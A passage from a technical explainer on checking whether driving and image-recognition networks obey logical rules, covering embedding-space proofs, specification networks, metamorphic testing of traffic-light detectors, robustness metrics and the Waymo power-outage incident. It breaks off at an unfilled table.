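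If the head is a single linear layer, all four conditions are linear, and a standard solver needs at most a few seconds. A head with several layers would need a more powerful solver. If no *z* meets all four conditions, the rule holds everywhere within the bounds. The solver can also check rules in the opposite direction, such as hasCon(red light) → predict(brake). It then searches for an embedding that satisfies hasCon(red light) but scores "accelerate" above "brake", and repeats the search for every other command.

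Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the network brakes if *z*₁ + *z*₂ > 1. "Red light" exceeds "green light" by *z*₁ − 0.5*z*₂, and the rule is that "red light" must be stronger whenever the network brakes. Two braking images have the embeddings (1.0, 1.2) and (0.5, 0.6), and both satisfy the rule, with "red light" stronger by 0.4 and 0.2. The smallest box containing both embeddings spans *z*₁ from 0.5 to 1.0 and *z*₂ from 0.6 to 1.2. The rule fails in this box because the solver finds the point (0.5, 1.2), where the network brakes but "green light" is stronger by 0.1.

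### The case study on RIVAL10

RIVAL10 is a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as truck, car and frog, with labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and metallic. Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. Its embedding has 512 numbers, and its head is a single linear layer.

The researchers called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 strength predicates that should be true of trucks. The ten classes together have 522. Most of the 72 held for a high proportion of the truck photographs in the test set, but those involving "text" did not. The researchers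 then tried to prove rules only for predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images.

They chose the bounds on the embedding in three ways, each time taking the lowest and highest value of every number in it over some group of images.

| Images that set the bounds | Result |
|---|---|
| All images that the network assigns to the class | Largest violations |
| Only those that it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
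| Groups that activate the same pattern of neurons (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller still overall, with different rules failing in different boxes |

In the boxes for the whole truck class, the rule rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > colored-eyes had a large violation. All the rules held in three of the 21 small boxes, but each of those boxes contained a single embedding, so each proof covered no more than a test on one image would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the rules hold only in small regions.

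They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using 37 rules for trucks and 32 for cars. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation to either side of the class average. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 in that box to about 6 in one eight times as wide. These numbers are hard to interpret because the violation is computed after the length of *v* has cancelled. It therefore grows with the length of the vectors that the box allows, as well as with the difference between the two cosine similarities, which is at most 2.

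### What a proof in embedding space covers

A successful proof applies to every image whose embedding lies in the box, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the box also contains vectors that no image produces. In the two-number example, the counterexample (0.5, 1.2) combines the first number of one image with the second number of the other, and perhaps no photograph produces both. With 512 numbers, a box has 2⁵¹² corners, and 26,000 photographs can come near only a tiny share of them. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations they found to such unrealistic vectors. They would prefer to check only vectors that come from realistic images, but nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically.

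The box can also be too small. Suppose the bounds come from 2,600 truck photographs. The chance that a new truck photograph exceeds the highest value recorded for a given number is 1 in 2,601, and the chance that it falls below the lowest is the same. There are 1,024 bounds, so if the network's numbers varied independently, about a third of new truck photographs would break at least one. The numbers are correlated, which lowers this share, but even ordinary images will sometimes fall outside the box. A foggy image is more likely to do so, because fog can shift many of the numbers at once. A proof about clear images would then not apply to it. A program can detect this with little computation by comparing the embedding with the bounds.

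Inside the box, the proof is about vectors called "red light" and "green light". A method is sound if it never proves something false, and Mangal and colleagues state that theirs is sound only relative to the concept map, which comprises the caption vectors and the affine map. If CLIP's direction for "red light" tracks glowing red objects of any kind, the solver can correctly prove predict(brake) → red light > green light for a network that brakes at tail lamps, and no solver can detect the mismatch. The evidence that a direction represents the concept it is named after is statistical, based on how often the predicates are true on images where they should be.

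The weak results for "text" show how hard it can be to locate the fault. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same ResNet18, map and photographs. Predicates such as text > tail often failed even on the 474 trucks that the network classified correctly, and they conclude that the network struggles to identify text. But Mangal and colleagues had found the same weakness when they computed the predicates from CLIP alone, so the fault may lie in CLIP's direction for "text". Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, add that CLIP's similarities can be imprecise for terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade before the embedding.

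A proved rule can also hold for a network that decides for the wrong reasons. Suppose the box in the two-number example only allows *z*₁ from 0.7 upwards. Then *z*₁ − 0.5*z*₂ is at least 0.1 everywhere, and the rule holds for any head, including one that brakes at random. An engineer can test whether the head contributes to the result by dropping the condition that the network brakes and running the check again. If "red light" is still stronger everywhere in the box, the rule follows from the box alone and gives no information about the decision.

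Finally, a network can satisfy a rule over its own facts even when it misrepresents the scene. If the encoder represents a red light as green, the fact red(light) is false, so the rule "if red, brake" is satisfied even though the car drives on. To look for this kind of error, Hu and colleagues take images that the network misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly, and pass the network's embedding of each image through the map to CLIP's classifier. If the result is wrong, they attribute the error to the encoder, and if it is right, to the head. Of 145 such images, they attributed 61 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

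To validate this method, they damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. With damage throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. With damage in the head, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The mapped embedding therefore locates large faults well but some smaller ones badly. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) builds on the same map in a toolset for debugging and monitoring perception networks.

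### A second network as the predicate

Xie and colleagues' language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL), leaves the definition of a red light to a separate network *g*, which they call a specification network. Its notation comes from Hoare logic, a system for proving that computer programs are correct. For a driving network *f*, the braking rule without the distance becomes

{*x*₁ = *x*₂}
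*y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) ∧ *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂)
{*y*₂ = red → *y*₁ = brake}

The condition at the top requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle line runs them and stores their outputs, and the condition at the bottom must then be true. A rule can use several specification networks, so another network that estimates distances could supply the missing condition "less than 40 m". A rule can also run one network twice, which is how NESAL expresses local robustness.

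To check a rule, a program translates every neuron into equations. Suppose a neuron receives the values *a* and *b* with the weights 2 and −1, so that its weighted sum is *Y* = 2*a* − *b*. In the networks that Xie and colleagues tested, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero:

*X* = 0 if *Y* ≤ 0, and *X* = *Y* if *Y* > 0

The equations for all the neurons describe exactly what *f* and *g* compute. The program adds the rule's premise and the opposite of its conclusion, here that *g* outputs "red" and *f* does not output "brake". A solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If none exist, the rule holds for every possible input. Otherwise, the solution includes the pixel values of an image that breaks the rule.

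Xie and colleagues used Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. The standard version could not process queries about several networks, so they extended its input format and made it track which variable belongs to which network, without substantially changing its core. VNN-LIB, the field's common query format, had a similar restriction because its designers had local robustness in mind, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds support for several networks, which NESAL rules need, and for hidden layers, which rules over probes or embeddings need.

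The method's weakness is that the number of possible cases doubles with every additional neuron. Each ReLU is either at zero or active, so *n* of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. In Xie and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment with a class detector as *g*, the two networks had 51 hidden neurons between them, which allows up to about 2 quadrillion combinations. Solvers can exclude most of these without trying them, but *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), which deals with networks that feed probabilistic rules, states that methods based on such solvers can't scale to large images and networks. Con_spec avoids this problem by leaving out the encoder, so it covers embeddings in a box. A NESAL proof covers images directly, but so far only for very small networks.

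### What the NESAL experiments found

Xie and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, and tested three properties on each. They shrank the sign images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep the proofs manageable.

| Property | Traffic signs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| If *g* recognises a class, *f* outputs that class | Proved for every network | Counterexamples, except for one timeout |
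| If the image resembles the training data and *f* outputs a class, *f* is confident | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| *f* and *g* compute nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

With five repetitions and various settings, this made 2,200 tasks, and 50 ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues note that they did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every possible input, including random noise, and two separately trained networks would normally disagree on some input. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the images is the reason. It is also possible that *g* never recognises the class, in which case the rule holds trivially. The solver could rule this out by finding an input on which *g* outputs "yes", but Xie and colleagues do not report such a query. For the car, it would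 be sensible to run this query with every proof and to test *g* on real red lights.

The second property uses an autoencoder as a specification network, to restrict the rule to images like those the autoencoder was trained on. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, and it usually does so poorly for images unlike its training data. The rule can therefore apply to *f* only when the autoencoder reproduces the image well. Without this condition, Xie and colleagues' counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none resembled a real digit. Adding the condition produced examples that looked much more like digits. A developer can learn more from a realistic street scene in which the car fails to brake than from noise that *g* happens to classify as a red light. But the proof then covers only images that the autoencoder reproduces well, which may exclude foggy scenes.

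### When the specification network is wrong

Because *g* is a trained network, it makes mistakes of its own. How much they matter depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose a solver has proved that *f* brakes on every image for which *g* outputs "red", and suppose *g* recognises 98% of the red lights in a large test. Then *f* brakes for at least 98% of those lights. The proof adds little here, because the engineers could have measured *f*'s braking directly on the same images. It becomes useful when someone tests *g* on new images. If *g* recognises 95% of red lights in fog, every driving network that has passed the proof also brakes for at least 95% of them, so nobody has to test each network again.

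The red lights that *g* misses are the dangerous ones. The rule doesn't apply to them, so the proof succeeds whether or not *f* brakes, and there is no counterexample to reveal the problem.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If *g* mistakes 1% of other scenes for red lights, *f* has to brake in all of those scenes to satisfy the rule. A better driving network would fail the check because it wouldn't brake in them. The solver would return one of *g*'s false alarms as a counterexample, and a person looking at it could see that *g* was wrong. This is a reason to value the method more for its counterexamples than for its proofs.

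Besides training *g* on separate data, Xie and colleagues suggest that companies could share specification networks in public repositories, or that regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference versions. A shared network would probably get more testing than one made by a single team, but if it failed to detect a red light, every manufacturer's proof would fail to cover that case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses image-generating networks in the specification to represent distribution shifts, and acknowledges that its guarantee is only as good as those networks.

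Dankworth and Schwalbe also object that a separately trained network adds effort and has no connection to what *f* has learned. They prefer linear probes on *f* itself. Rules over such probes test whether *f*'s decision is consistent with its internal representation of the scene, but they cannot reveal that this representation is wrong, whereas rules over the outputs of an independent *g* can.

Logical rules applied to a model's own statements cannot check whether those statements match the image. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that translates a vision-language model's written findings on medical images into structured facts. It then uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to check whether those facts and a set of clinical rules logically imply the stated diagnosis. A report with an invented finding passes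 if the diagnosis follows from it. Similarly, a driving model that labels a red light as green and drives on would pass a rule against driving through red lights.

### Searching for violations

An engineer who mainly wants counterexamples doesn't need a complete solver. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attaching probes to a trained network and searching for small pixel changes that break a rule relating the probes' concepts to the network's output, such as red ∧ octagonal → stop sign.

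To measure how close a rule is to failing, the search replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Commonly, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, and "if A, then B" is treated as "not A, or B". Suppose the probes give red(light) 0.9 and distance(light) < 40 m 0.8, and the network gives braking 0.95. The left-hand side of the braking rule is then 0.8, and the rule has the value max(0.2, 0.95) = 0.95. If a change to the pixels lowers braking to 0.1 without changing the probe outputs, the rule's value falls to 0.2. The program computes which pixel changes lower the value fastest, applies a small step, and repeats until the rule fails or the total change reaches a set limit.

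Ordinary attacks of this kind search only for images that change the network's output. A search for rule violations can also find images on which the output stays the same but the probe no longer detects the fact that should support it. For the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign", it may find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the probe no longer detects an octagon. However, a rule can also be broken because the probe is wrong. If the search makes the probe detect a red light when the light is green, the car is right to drive on.

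In a longer paper with the same title, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks improve when they train on the images that such a search finds. In one experiment, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into traffic-sign images, a different one for each class, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. A vision transformer trained this way had an F1 score of 0.132. Further training raised the score to 0.926 with images from an ordinary attack and to 0.939 with images that broke the rules. A control that made the network follow the rules more closely gave 0.925. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on altered images of any kind, and the rules added about 0.01. Against new ordinary attacks, the network trained on rule-breaking images scored 0.676, clearly worse than the 0.885 of the network trained on ordinary attacks.

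Dankworth and colleagues also measured the share of rules that the networks satisfied, but chose not to use it as their main result. A network that relied on the rectangles could score high because the probes never detected the concepts on the left-hand side of the rules. A report that a car's network satisfies the braking rule on 99% of images should therefore also state in how many of those images the network detected a red light.

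## How to test whether a fact survives a changed image

The rule "if the light is red, brake" won't trigger braking at a red light if fog makes red(light) evaluate to false. To test for this, engineers can use a program to alter a labeled image, then work out the correct answer from the original label and the alteration. This avoids the slow work of collecting foggy images and labeling them by hand, and it helps when the conditions to be tested are rare.

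### Deciding the expected answer first

The fact red(light) should keep its value after a change that preserves it, such as adding thin fog, and should change value after an edit that alters it, such as recolouring the lamp. Software testers call this kind of required relationship between the outputs before and after a change a metamorphic relation. They can use it to find errors without labelling the altered image, because if two outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

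A test needs changes that leave the fact true, such as adding fog to a photo of a red traffic light, and changes that make it false, such as recolouring the lamp. A network that answers "red" for every traffic light would pass the fog test, and only recolouring would reveal the problem. Recolouring isn't enough on its own either, because a network that changes its answer after any change to the image would pass that test but fail in fog.

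A network can pass both the fog test and the recolouring test and still be wrong. If it classifies every red light as green and every green light as red, its answer stays the same in fog and changes when the light is recoloured, as both tests require. Only the label of the original photograph reveals the swap, so the engineer also has to check the network's first answer against that label.

A test of an estimated distance needs a tolerance, since a harmless change to the image may shift the estimate by a few centimetres. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests that alter driving scenes with an image-generating model and require only that the error stay within a set threshold. One test narrows the lane but keeps its direction and angle. The method accepts a generated image only if it fits the conditions the car is designed for.

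### TigAug's twelve alterations

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply metamorphic relations to traffic light detectors. Their tool alters labelled photographs in twelve ways.

| Family | Alterations | What the detector should return |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | The same boxes and colours |
| Camera | Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | The same boxes and colours |
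| Traffic light | Recolour, move, add, rotate, shrink | Boxes and colours that have changed as the lights have |

Let *m*(*x*) be the detector's list of boxes and colours for image *x*, and τ the alteration. For weather and camera changes, the relation is

*m*(τ(*x*)) = *m*(*x*)

For edits to the lights themselves, it is

*m*(τ(*x*)) = τ(*m*(*x*))

On the right-hand side, the program applies the edit to the old list, for example by replacing "red" with "green". The detector's list for the edited image should match the result.

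To recolour a red or green traffic light, the program cuts it out, fills the hole with matching background, and shifts its hue from red to green or the reverse. It then turns the light upside down, so that the red lamp is still at the top, and blends it back into the photograph. It recolours all the red and green lights in the image together and leaves yellow ones alone, so that two lights for the same direction don't contradict each other. Because colour and lamp position change together, the edit cannot show which of the two the detector uses.

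Whether an edit preserves a fact depends on the predicate. To shrink the lights, the program adds a border that widens the image by 320 pixels, fills the border with invented scenery, and scales the image back to its original size. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, this reduces each light to 80% of its former height, so a light 34 m away appears to be 42.5 m away. For this image, red(light) should stay true, but distance(light) < 40 m should become false. Rotation may also change which light governs the car's lane, because it turns some left arrows into straight-ahead arrows.

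Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two datasets, LISA from California (36,265 images) and Bosch (10,300 images), and held back a sixth of each for testing. The table gives mean average precision on the unaltered images and its average over the twelve alterations.

| Detector | LISA, original | LISA, altered | Bosch, original | Bosch, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.283 | 0.163 |
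| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.220 | 0.156 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.155 | 0.081 |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.037 |

The average drop was 39.8%. Rotation caused the largest drop (63.9%), followed by motion blur (63.5%) and fog (50.3%). Shrinking the lights caused the smallest (17.1%). Under weather and camera changes, the detectors missed lights, gave them the wrong colour, or mistook a car's tail lamp for a traffic light. When the program edited one light, the detectors sometimes identified it correctly but missed or mislabelled an unedited one beside it.

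These percentages measure relative drops in precision, not the share of facts that changed. Lu and colleagues average precision over ten minimum overlaps between the predicted box and the true one, from 50% to 95%. If a detector draws a 10-pixel-wide box one pixel too far to the left, the overlap is 82%, so the box fails three of the ten minimums even though the light's colour is right and red(light) is still true. Relative drops can also mislead when the starting value is low. SSD lost only 35.4% on Bosch, but its precision was already close to zero.

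Some of the altered images were also unfair tests. Two graduate students spent two person-months sorting the LISA images into natural and unnatural ones, and a third settled disagreements in the trial rounds. On average, they rejected 27.9% of the images per alteration. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure, motion blur and shrinking, and between 32% and 56% for the rest. Most of the rejected snow and fog images hid the lights from people too. The detectors' performance dropped less when Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, so part of the drop attributed to fog comes from images on which no detector could have been right.

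Lu and colleagues also retrained the detectors on altered images. After training on all twelve alterations, YOLOv5 scored 0.608 on the altered LISA test images, almost matching its original score on the unaltered ones. Its score on the unaltered images also rose slightly. The same program, with the same settings, produced the altered images for both training and testing, so the result shows that a detector can learn this program's fog, but real fog may look different.

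### Classifying changes by their source

TigAug covers weather, some camera faults and some geometry. A fuller test plan also needs changes that no image editor can make from an ordinary photograph. The table lists the main sources of changed images and the right answer for each when the lamp was red in the original scene.

| Source of the change | Example at the junction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
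| Sensor noise and blur | Grainy image at night | Red, while the colour is still visible |
| Weather | Fog, snow, glare from a low sun | Red, while the lamp is still visible |
| Geometry | Tilted camera, light farther away | Red, but the distance may change |
| Worst-case perturbation | Tiny pixel changes chosen to cause an error | Red |
| New place or device | Lights hung above the road, new camera | Red, but there may be no original image to compare |
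| State outside the vocabulary | Power cut | None of the listed colours |

Noise changes pixels at random, and a network may withstand thousands of noisy samples. To find a worst-case perturbation, an attacker, or a tester imitating one, uses the network's own calculations to search for the small change that does the most harm. If the search fails, a harmful change may still exist, because the tester may not have searched well enough.

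Images from a new city cannot be paired with images of the same scene in the original city, as foggy and clear copies can. Engineers can therefore compare accuracy in the two cities but cannot count how many facts changed. Polley and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they measured the loss of accuracy on their own drives in Karlsruhe. To get pairs for a new camera, engineers can mount it beside the old one and record the same junction with both. A simulator can also render pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, like those in the study of small driving models.

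Images taken in new places often lack a link between an object and its background that the training images contained by accident. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are on a beach and only 15% are underwater. A network trained on such images may fail to recognise a turtle without sand around it.

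One tool automatically looks for links like the one between sand and turtles. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand. The tool then runs two tests for each class of image. For turtles, it covers the region that shows sand and measures how far confidence in "turtle" falls, then shows only that region and measures how much confidence is left. If sand contributes little to recognising turtles but appears with them unusually often, the tool marks it as a bias.

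The same tool can sort test images by the concepts they contain. For the car, engineers could separate images of red lights with a queue of cars from images of red lights on an empty road and report the accuracy of red(light) for each group. A single average would hide a failure on empty roads if most test images showed a queue.

### When the light is off

A detector whose only classes are red, yellow and green must give an unlit traffic light a false colour or return no box. If it returns no box, red(light) becomes false under the closed world assumption, so the braking rule does not stop the car at a junction where nobody has a green light. None of TigAug's alterations switches a light off. An engineer could test this case by darkening the lit lamp in a photograph. The detector should then report neither red nor green, and should report "off" if it has that class.

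This state occurs on real roads, sometimes at many junctions at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where every driver stops and they take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. At some junctions the police directed traffic by hand, which, like a dark signal, is not covered by any list of lamp colours.

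Waymo (2026) gave more figures in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, not always at dark signals, and over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

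The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 taxis stalled. That is nearly twice the number of cars Waymo says were in the area, so the authority may have counted stops rather than cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage, and a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

Waymo says its cars can confidently recognise inactive traffic signals in most contexts. This is hard to judge because it gives no error rate, but by its account, the fault lay in the handling of doubtful cases. A test on single images would have missed that fault. If a car returns "unknown" for a dark signal and asks for help, the tester counts a success, but when hundreds of cars do the same within an hour, they overwhelm the people who have to respond.

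Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark blacked-out regions, so that its cars are notified of a power cut before they encounter a dark traffic signal. Cyprus Mail also quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that regulators should now require proof that such fleets can handle an earthquake.

### How strong the change should be

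Image-editing programs have no common scale of severity. For example, Lu and colleagues set fog to severity 2 and motion blur to a 15 × 15 pixel square, and nobody can tell from these numbers which is more severe.

Physical units are an improvement for a single kind of change. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which 95% of a lamp's light is lost from the beam. If the visibility is *V*, the share that arrives directly from a lamp at distance *d* is

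0.05^(*d*/*V*)

At a visibility of 100 m, the camera receives 55% of the light from a lamp 20 m away, 30% from one at 40 m and 9% from one at 80 m. A program that adds the same haze to the whole photograph may therefore hide the near lamp too much and the distant one too little.

To compare fog with blur, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure severity by how much each change hurts human accuracy. They convert every accuracy *p* into the logit ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 or 1, and compute

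Δ = (mean logit on altered images − mean logit on unaltered images) / standard deviation on unaltered images

Suppose people name the colour of a traffic light correctly in 95% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones. The logits of these accuracies are 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation between people on clear images is 0.5 logits, the severity of the fog is (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.1. For simplicity, this treats the logit of the average as the average logit. A blur with the same score is equally hard for people, even if it looks nothing like fog.

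Xu and colleagues applied this score to existing data from people who sorted pictures into 16 kinds of object, under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The scores fell into four groups, named reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance. The researchers advise leaving that group out when comparing networks with people, since agreement means little when both are guessing.

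Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers under milder distortion, but less humanlike errors under severe distortion. Averaging over all strengths would also have hidden this reversal. The scale is based on four people per combination and on everyday objects, so a scale for traffic lights would need its own measurements, preferably with drivers.

A test can also mislead if the network was trained on similar alterations. ImageNet-C, for years the standard set of altered photographs, contains noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets of billions of web images already include all of these. A good score may therefore reflect that training, and gives little idea of how the network would perform on unfamiliar alterations.

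Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as building the picture from small unrelated images or covering it with stickers. Each has five strengths, set so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance for either people or one particular vision transformer. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 kinds of object. The best networks matched or beat the best of these people. Because real roads don't look like these distorted pictures, the test stands in for changes nobody has anticipated and cannot replace a test with fog.

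### When "unknown" is the right answer

If a change to the image removes the evidence for the original label, that label is no longer the right answer. When a lorry hides a traffic light, for example, a person cannot tell its colour, and a network's answer of "red" is a guess even if the light is red.

Engineers can set the expected answer by showing the altered images to drivers. If nearly all drivers name the right colour, the network should too. If they do no better than chance, the expected answer is "unknown". For images in between, the test can accept the right colour or "unknown", but not a wrong colour. A network that always returned "unknown" would pass on every image except the clear ones, so the report should also state how often the network returns "unknown" on images that drivers find clear.

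However, an image may still contain the evidence even when people fail the test. To find out how much evidence remained in their test images, Li and colleagues trained a large network on images with exactly the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
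| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The pictures therefore still contained information that the network had not been using. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relied on cues that people would not use, such as the background. That would be a concern on the road, where a queue of cars might lead a network to return "red" for a lamp that is not visible. To check for this, an engineer can paint over the whole traffic light in the image and leave the queue in place. If the network still returns "red", it is inferring the colour from the traffic.

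### Measuring how many facts change

Suppose engineers extract 1,000 true-or-false facts from clear images, and 950 are right. They then add fog that should not alter any of them. With the fog, 40 of the right facts turn wrong and 20 of the wrong facts turn right.

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clear | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Wrong when clear | 20 | 30 | 50 |
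| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Suppose that changing the images makes 40 of 1,000 facts wrong and corrects 20 others, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. The accuracy loss is 2 percentage points, but the flip rate is (40 + 20)/1,000 = 6%, because the 20 corrections offset half of the new errors in the accuracy but count as flips. With 40 changes in each direction, accuracy would stay the same and 8% of the facts would flip.

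Of the 950 initially correct facts, 40 (4.2%) flipped. This rate isolates the harm the fog does and allows a fairer comparison between networks with different initial accuracies. The initially wrong facts flipped far more often, at 20 of 50 (40%). Fog rarely makes objects easier to see, so many of these facts probably had scores close to the threshold, where any disturbance can flip them.

When an edit changes a fact, the network's answer should flip, so the measure is the share of initially correct facts that change to the required new value. A network that always returns "red" would have a flip rate of 0% in fog and would also score 0% on this measure.

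When a program extracts a whole list of facts, a flip rate can look deceptively low. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 predicates. In the clear image, the true ones are red(light), near(light), pedestrian(road) and wet(road). In fog, the program returns red(light), pedestrian(road) and car(ahead). Three of the 100 facts have flipped, or 3%. Jaccard overlap ignores the many facts that are false both times and compares only the sets of true ones:

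overlap = number of facts in both sets / number of facts in either set

Here it is 2/5 = 0.4, where 1 would mean identical sets. Both measures weight all facts equally, so losing red(light) would affect them no more than losing wet(road).

For distances, the report should give both the mean absolute error and the mean signed error, in metres. Errors of +5 m and −5 m cancel out in the signed mean. The sign still matters because only an overestimate can place a near light beyond the 40 m limit. The report should also give how often the predicate itself flips, since that depends on how close the lights are to the limit.

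Red-light and green-light errors need separate rates because their consequences differ. A test could use 500 foggy images with a red light for the car's lane and 500 with a green one, all clear enough for drivers to see the colour.

| True colour | Read as red | Read as green | No light found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 440 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Green | 5 | 460 | 20 | 15 |

Overall accuracy is 90%. The network read 15 of the 500 red lights as green (3%) and 5 of the 500 green lights as red (1%). The first error can send the car into crossing traffic, while the second makes it stop without cause. The 25 red lights the network failed to find are as dangerous as the 15 it read as green. If the car brakes for "unknown", it will still drive through 40 of the 500 red lights (8%).

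### How much a clean test proves

A fact can hold on every test image and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 1%, this is about 5%, so a test with no failures in 300 images shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images with no failures. Three failures in 300 images give an observed rate of 1% but a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%.

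Only images that show a red light can be used to measure how often the network reads red as green. If a fifth of the images show one, checking that the network makes no such errors on 300 red lights takes 1,500 images.

The images must also be independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and adding 300 different amounts of fog to one photograph still tests only one junction. If 300 frames come from ten junctions and the network either succeeds or fails on all the frames from each junction, the engineer has only ten independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

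Testing many alterations raises the chance of a false assurance. With twelve independent tests, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one upper bound on the failure rate is too low can reach 46%. To be 95% confident that all twelve failure rates are below 1%, engineers need about 550 images without a failure for each alteration.

Each bound also applies only to the kind of image in the sample. A test on three hundred Californian photographs with computer-generated fog can bound the failure rate for that fog in California, but not for real fog in Karlsruhe.

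## What tests on changed images have found

When fog reaches the camera, it can change the facts that a network reports, its decision, both or neither. The bottleneck head from the earlier example brakes if

4 red + 4 near + 8 pedestrian − 6

is above zero. Suppose a clear image gives red = 0.80, near = 0.75 and pedestrian = 0. The score is 0.2, and the car brakes. If fog lowers red to 0.74, the score becomes −0.04 and the car drives on, although both facts are still true at a threshold of 0.5. Now suppose a pedestrian is on the road as well, and fog lowers red from 0.9 to 0.1. The fact red(light) becomes false, but the car brakes either way because of the pedestrian.

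An answer can also stay the same because it never depended on the image.

### Bottleneck models and standard classifiers

A bottleneck might protect a decision because it discards everything except the named concepts. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models could be more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks, but Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that attacks easily change the concept values themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile* that such results conflict only because the studies measured different things under different kinds of change.

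Researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same network. They made the test images with generators, which are networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. One generator makes birds like those in CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The other makes pictures of the ten classes in RIVAL-10. Each generator has an internal layer of concepts, 15 for the birds and 18 for RIVAL-10. The researchers changed each picture by either adding noise to the random numbers or flipping some concepts between present and absent. They kept only pictures on which both classifiers agreed at first, then counted how often each classifier changed its answer.

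The table gives results for the birds, averaged over five random subsets of 200 pictures. The last column shows how far the bottleneck model's concept vector moved.

| Change | Standard: answers changed (%) | Bottleneck: answers changed (%) | Movement of concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
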